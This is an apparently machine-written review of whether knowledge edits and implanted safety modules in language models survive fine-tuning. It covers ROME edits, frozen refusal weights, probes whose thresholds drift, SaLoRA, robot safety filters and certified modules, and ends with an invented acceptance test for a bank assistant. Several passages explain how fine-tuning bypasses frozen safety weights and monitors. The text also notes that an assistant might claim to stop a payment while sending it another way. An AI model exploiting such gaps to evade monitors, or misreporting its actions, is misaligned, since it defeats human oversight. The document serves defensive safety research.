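Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit overrides the old fact by producing a much stronger signal. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME contributes about 35 times as much as usual to the score of the target answer. Later attention heads concentrate on this signal, and the old fact no longer reaches the output, although the later MLPs still process it much as before. When the mask was active during editing, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98 to 38 percent. A ROME edit is therefore close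 to a wrapper around the old fact, like the one that fine-tuning put around the compiled letter counter. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change can also reveal the edited layer.

Changing the prompt alone can sometimes bring back the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer before the question. Llama-3 8B then returned to the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases after AlphaEdit edits and 55 percent after ROME edits, even though both methods had scored 100 percent on the plain question. These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because they come from a test built from cases where this kind of prompt had already worked. The prompt also contains the old answer, so the model could partly be copying it. The mask experiment is better evidence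 because its prompts don't mention the old answer.

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old fact often doesn't return. In one case from *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*, ROME changed a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2 percent after the edit to 29.7 percent after 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning on web text. After two epochs, the top answer was "Intel", at 24.7 percent, followed by Nokia and Google. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar case, in which an answer edited from Paris to Philadelphia ended up as London.

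Both findings can be true because the mask removes precisely the weights that the edit depends on, while fine-tuning only weakens the edit. What remains may still block the old answer and favor other answers of the same kind, such as technology companies. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove a malicious edit may therefore get a third answer that is also wrong.

### How far these rates apply to circuits

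A stored association needs one key to produce one value. An algorithm such as the compiled letter counter has several steps, and each step has to produce values that the next can use. If a circuit had six steps that failed independently, and each had an 85 percent chance of surviving fine-tuning (about the rate for MEMIT edits in GPT-J after LoRA), all six would survive about 38 percent of the time. The steps probably wouldn't fail independently, because fine-tuning changes them together.

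An edited answer can lose two thirds of its probability and still be the top prediction, as "Apple" was after 0.4 epochs. But a slightly inexact counter fails on long strings, so testing a circuit only on a few familiar inputs could make it look more durable than it is.

Other differences favor circuits. The studies of edits deliberately used training data unrelated to the edited facts, so no gradient helped maintain the edits. A circuit used often during later training would get such gradients, as the noise gates did when Li and colleagues trained them on noisy images. A circuit can also have its own directions in the residual stream, while an edit shares a matrix with thousands of other facts.

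The ROME paper covers only a narrow kind of knowledge and leaves out logical, spatial and numerical knowledge. Each edit also works in only one direction, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris doesn't add it to the landmarks the model recalls when asked about Paris. The survival rates are therefore most relevant to implants that resemble a stored fact, such as a unit that responds to one stored pattern with one fixed output. They don't predict how likely a circuit with several steps is to survive, but they are a reason to retest such a circuit after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data is unrelated to it.

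## What the evidence implies for trusted safety modules

A *trusted safety module* is an implanted component that is meant to enforce or report on a safety property, and whose behavior someone has specified and checked. It might hold payments above a limit or flag requests for dangerous instructions. If later training disables the module, the model may seem normal until the rare occasion when the module should act, whereas a model that loses an edited fact gives a wrong answer.

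### Three designs and three guarantees

Engineers can run a safety module outside the network, as a separate program that can block the network's inputs or outputs. They can also build it into the network and either freeze its weights or let training change them.

In every design, the module protects only if it computes its specified function, its inputs mean what the specification assumes, and its result governs the output, so that nothing it rejects gets through by another path.

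| Guarantee | Outside check | Frozen part inside | Trainable part inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes its function | Training can't change it | Training can't change its weights | Training can overwrite it |
| Receives faithful inputs | Holds if it reads the original data | Earlier layers can change what they send | Earlier layers can change what they send |
| Governs the output | Holds if every output has to pass through it | Later layers can ignore it | Later layers can ignore it |

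A safety module with trainable weights is the weakest option, because hand-written weights can be so brittle that the first few updates destroy them. A check outside the network can also fail if it relies on the network's own summary of a request, because training can change what the summary means.

No published study seems to have followed a certified module in a large language model through later training. The closest evidence comes from attempts to protect safety behavior that models have learned, and from robots with hand-written safety filters.

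### Freezing the weights behind refusals

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during safety training, and later fine-tuning can undo this. Several groups have tried to find the weights responsible for refusal and freeze them. A frozen implant would face the same pressures from fine-tuning, although these weights aren't implants themselves, because nobody specified what they compute.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the same estimate as Jain and colleagues to score each weight in Llama-2-7B-chat for its effect on refusals of harmful requests. They then excluded weights that also mattered for general ability. Deleting less than 3 percent of the model's weights, chosen this way, made it answer nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent.

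A second experiment froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model then answered without a refusal phrase.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 29% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
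| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, which would mean that it bypassed the old mechanism.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They report that freezing a band of middle layers during fine-tuning preserved safety significantly better than training all the weights, with similar performance on the new task. To find the band, they compared a model's internal values on pairs of harmless requests with its values on pairs of one harmless and one malicious request. The two comparisons began to differ in the middle layers. They then set the band's boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how often the model refused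 innocent questions such as "How to kill the process?" The bands had five to nine layers, for example layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Why the freezing studies disagree

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, retested the published bands on the same four models. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Refusal rates on harmful test requests fell from more than 92 percent to between 0 and 19 percent. Freezing the band gave no clear advantage over freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

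In another experiment, Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. How well this preserved refusals depended heavily on the amount of harmful data. The model still refused after training on 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When 5 percent of a mixed training set was harmful, it refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests and still learned its new task. When 15 percent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Freezing can therefore protect a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it does not stop someone who chooses how many to include.

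The type of data may explain less. Lee and colleagues say the original tests of the safety layers used ordinary data or data with a hidden trigger, but Baek, in seminar slides about the safety-layers paper, also lists a test with harmful data. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, 50 harmless examples were enough to defeat the freeze, probably because examples of helpful answers also train a model to comply.

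Studies also differ in what they count. Wei and colleagues counted answers without a refusal phrase, while Li, Yao and colleagues measured how often answers were harmful. Lee and colleagues measured both, using the classifier Llama-Guard to judge harm. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing layers 0 to 20 left refusals near zero but lowered the share of unsafe answers from about 90 percent to between 23 and 63 percent. Many of the answers contained no standard refusal but included a legal or ethical warning. Counting harmful answers can therefore reveal protection that counting refusals misses. The published bands still offered little protection by the harm measure, though, since Llama-Guard rated 66 to 99 percent of those models' answers unsafe.

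*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing layers as effective at maintaining baseline safety but notes that it limits how well a model can adapt.

### Intact weights with the wrong inputs or no influence

Lee and colleagues also traced where the protection failed. They ran the original and the damaged Llama-3.1-8B on the same text and copied one layer's values from the original into the damaged model at every step. Doing this at layer 15 made the damaged model refuse again. Its later layers could still produce refusals if they received the right values, so this was mainly a failure of the second guarantee.

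They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training. The values in those layers were exactly the same as in the original model, but the retrained model still answered harmful requests. Copying values restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28 onward. Training had changed how the upper layers used a correct signal, so the third guarantee failed. In all six models tested this way, training on 100 harmful examples reduced refusals to 4 percent or less.

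A second experiment is a good stand-in for a frozen monitor inside a network. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the damaged models. The probes still usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, and these rankings scored between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with their original thresholds, the probes classified no more than 60 percent of requests correctly in 49 of 72 tests.

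The threshold failed because training had shifted the scores. Suppose a probe gives harmless requests a score of 2 and harmful ones a score of 6, and raises an alarm above 4. If fine-tuning lowers both scores by 3, to −1 and 3, harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones but no longer raise the alarm. When Lee and colleagues reset the threshold using only harmless requests, the probes' accuracy ranged from 45 to 97 percent. A frozen monitor may therefore need recalibration after every training run, and recalibration may not be enough to make it reliable.

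### Fixed modules that limit what fine-tuning can change

Engineers can also freeze a module that restricts the updates themselves. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do this for LoRA, whose added matrix is the product of two small trainable ones, B and A. They place a fixed matrix C after the product:

output = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x, with C = I − UUᵀ.

W holds the layer's original weights. B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of B and A, so the added term is zero when training begins. The columns of U are the 32 directions that account for most of the layer's output on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. C removes these directions from whatever the adapter adds. For example, if U contained only the direction of the first coordinate and the adapter's output were (3, 4), C would change it to (0, 4).

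The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that produced unsafe answers, before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Safe LoRA is an earlier method that corrects the adapter after training.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

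Preserving safety didn't reduce performance on the new task. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 62.9 percent with SaLoRA and 59.2 percent with LoRA at the same adapter size. SaLoRA's advantage depended on choosing the adapter's starting values to suit the task. With LoRA's usual starting values, it did worse than LoRA.

These results are encouraging for ordinary fine-tuning, but the test was fairly mild. The training data contained no harmful examples, and the prompts used to build C came from the same collection as the test prompts. C also limits only what an adapter adds in its own layer. An adapter in an earlier layer can change x, and therefore Wx, possibly along the protected directions. But a probe trained on the original model worked about as well after SaLoRA training, which suggests that such changes were small.

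Newer methods are variations on the same idea. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) combines a set of safety-sensitive directions with a second set intended to resist harmful changes. *CSULoRA* (2026) corrects a finished adapter, keeping the part consistent with the model's safety training and shrinking the rest gradually instead of deleting it. Lee and colleagues compared a correction in the style of Safe LoRA with shrinking the whole update by the same amount. The correction worked better after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but not when attackers had designed the training to resist repair.

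### Robots trained with a safety filter

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test of an outside check because engineers can write some physical safety rules as equations. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy (the trained controller) proposes, lets safe actions through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible.

One common kind uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe positions and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot whose velocity v the policy controls directly, the filter requires

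∇h · v ≥ −αh,

where ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, a robot half a meter away may approach at no more than half a meter per second. The filter would cut a proposed speed of 2 meters per second to 0.5.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer around randomly placed obstacles, with and without such a filter. Some policies also received a *safety reward*, which penalized them for proposing actions that the filter had to correct. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 new environments.

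| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the filter, the policy trained only with it did worse than a policy that had never had one, probably because the filter had prevented the collisions it could have learned from. A module that works well during training can therefore leave the rest of the system less safe if the module later fails.

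The safety reward taught the policy to avoid obstacles by itself. It accounts for almost all of the policy's performance without the filter at run time, since adding the filter during training raised success by less than one percentage point. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both the reward and the filter, and it climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter at run time.

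If the filter stays in place, dependence on it is less of a problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and run with the same suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training with the filter so that the policy can learn to account for its corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies for a competitive robot game also train and run with the same filter and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions.

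A safety filter can protect even a poor policy. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions in four simulated traffic scenarios without the filter, and had none with it.

But filters can stop a system from doing its job. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that a filtered controller may settle in the wrong place or get stuck in a loop. If an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, for example, the filter may remove the robot's forward motion, so that it stays safe but never reaches the goal.

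Filters also need accurate inputs. The filter in the wall example works only if it receives the robot's correct distance from the wall, and Yang and colleagues cite noisy position estimates as an obstacle to using filters on real robots.

### What a certificate proves

The first guarantee is the easiest to prove. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks that a language model had written, one after correcting a single number. Each certificate proves that the network gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain. Of the other three, one calculates income tax to within $1.90, and two interpret noisy signals, for which no exact answer exists.

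Their method has to account for rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in a neuron's sum add up to no more than this limit, the computer can add the terms in any order without rounding error. Running every possible input then proves that the network is correct on any computer that uses standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

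Some domains have too many inputs to test one by one. A checker for 16-digit card numbers has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but verifying it digit by digit requires distinguishing only 145 internal states. The whole proof took about a tenth of a second.

Certificates can find errors that ordinary tests miss. A network that calculates shortest routes had passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but the certificate showed that it is exact only for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed single weights in certified networks to see which changes broke them. Tests with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of 567 harmful changes.

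A certificate doesn't show that the symbols reaching the module are right. For example, a proof that a car stops for the symbol "pedestrian" doesn't show that the car correctly identifies pedestrians. The specification can also be wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an outdated tax schedule would pass certification as easily as the current one.

A proof about the module also doesn't cover the third guarantee, because it doesn't limit what later layers do with the module's answer. Engineers could prove the third guarantee separately if the wiring is simple enough, for instance if a switch outside the network blocks every output that the module rejects. The second guarantee is much harder to prove for a module that depends on language. It would require an exact definition of "dangerous request" and a proof that the network recognizes every possible wording.

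### Installed modules or safety learned throughout the network

The main argument for installed modules is that people can check them. An engineer knows what a module should do, can certify a small one in about a minute, and can repeat the proof or rewrite the module's weights after every training run. Nobody can do this with a tendency to refuse spread over billions of learned weights.

The opposing view is that safety depends too much on general understanding for a separate module to provide it. A model has to understand a request before it can tell whether the request is harmful. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most safety-relevant component of each weight matrix, the model's average accuracy on general tests fell from 58 to 38 percent. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safety doesn't occupy a separate set of directions, and cites earlier work in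 which freezing safety-related weights failed to preserve safety. Wei and colleagues suggest that safety might be more robust if it were harder to isolate from the network's other abilities.

However, learned safety often does not survive further training, even on harmless data. Its overlap with general ability may also be partly avoidable. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes this overlap in the original weights, but rewrites the weights in a form meant to separate safety-critical parts from those that adapt to a new task.

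The better choice depends on whether someone can write down the rule. A minimum distance or a payment limit is exact, so a module can enforce it without the network having to learn it. Deception and dangerous advice have no exact definition, so a module has to rely on a trained network to detect them, and its guarantee can be no better than that detection.

Where an exact rule exists, Yang and colleagues' results support using both a filter and a safety reward, because the policy trained with both still did well without the filter. But engineers can't simply apply this method inside a language model, because training against an internal monitor can teach the network to evade it.

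### An acceptance test after a training run

Suppose a bank's assistant can order transfers of up to $1 million, and a person has to approve any transfer above $10,000. In this invented example, earlier layers read two values from the conversation: the amount in whole dollars, a, and a mark p, which is 1 if someone has approved the transfer and 0 otherwise. A frozen module then computes

hold = ReLU(a − 10,000 − 1,000,000p) − ReLU(a − 10,001 − 1,000,000p).

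For an unapproved transfer of $12,500, this gives 2,500 − 2,499 = 1, and the assistant should stop the transfer. With approval, both terms are zero. The bank has just used new customer conversations to fine-tune everything except the module. The engineers set the pass marks before that training began.

To check the module's function, the engineers run all 2,000,002 combinations of amount and approval through it as it will run in the finished product, including its number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, both 10,000 and 10,001 round to 9,984, so the two terms would always cancel and the module would never stop a transfer. The engineers also break copies of the module on purpose to make sure that the test detects the faults.

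Next, the engineers compare the network's values of the inputs a and p with human labels on 3,000 ordinary requests and 3,000 unusual ones, such as those with amounts written in words or customers who change the amount halfway through. All 6,000 requests are for unapproved transfers above the limit. If the network makes no errors on 3,000 requests, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar requests is below 0.1 percent.

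Testers force the module's output to 1 on 1,000 requests for small transfers, which should stop every payment. They check the bank's own records, because the assistant might say it has stopped a payment but still send it by another route, such as a standing order. They also force the output to 0 on 1,000 large unapproved requests. If the assistant still stops most of them, it has bypassed the module.

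**Side effects and limits.** The remaining checks follow Lee and colleagues' advice for testing defenses. One repair in their study restored refusals to 98 percent, but the repaired model also refused 66 percent of harmless requests, so the engineers count how many legitimate transfers the module holds. They then fine-tune copies of the assistant on increasing amounts of data, including data from a tester who knows how the module works, and record when the protection fails. They also train a copy without the module in the same way to measure how much of the protection comes from the module.

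| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every input to the module | No errors | 0 errors |
| 3,000 ordinary requests | No large amount read as small | 0 errors |
| 3,000 unusual requests | No large amount read as small | 41 errors |
| 1,000 small transfers, result forced to 1 | No money moves | 0 transfers |
| 3,000 legitimate transfers | Fewer than 15 held | 6 held |
| Further fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations | All checks above still pass | Not run |

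The module fails because the network now misreads some amounts, for example reading "twelve thousand five hundred" as 500. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this. If one in a hundred large requests has unusual wording, the module still stops 99.99 percent of unapproved large requests.

The engineers could train the network on more labeled amounts, but that would change the network again, and they would have to repeat every check. Moving the module outside the network would be better, with the amount taken from the transfer order that the bank's software receives. The order contains the exact sum that will leave the account, however the customer phrased the request. The approval mark should come from the bank's records for the same reason.
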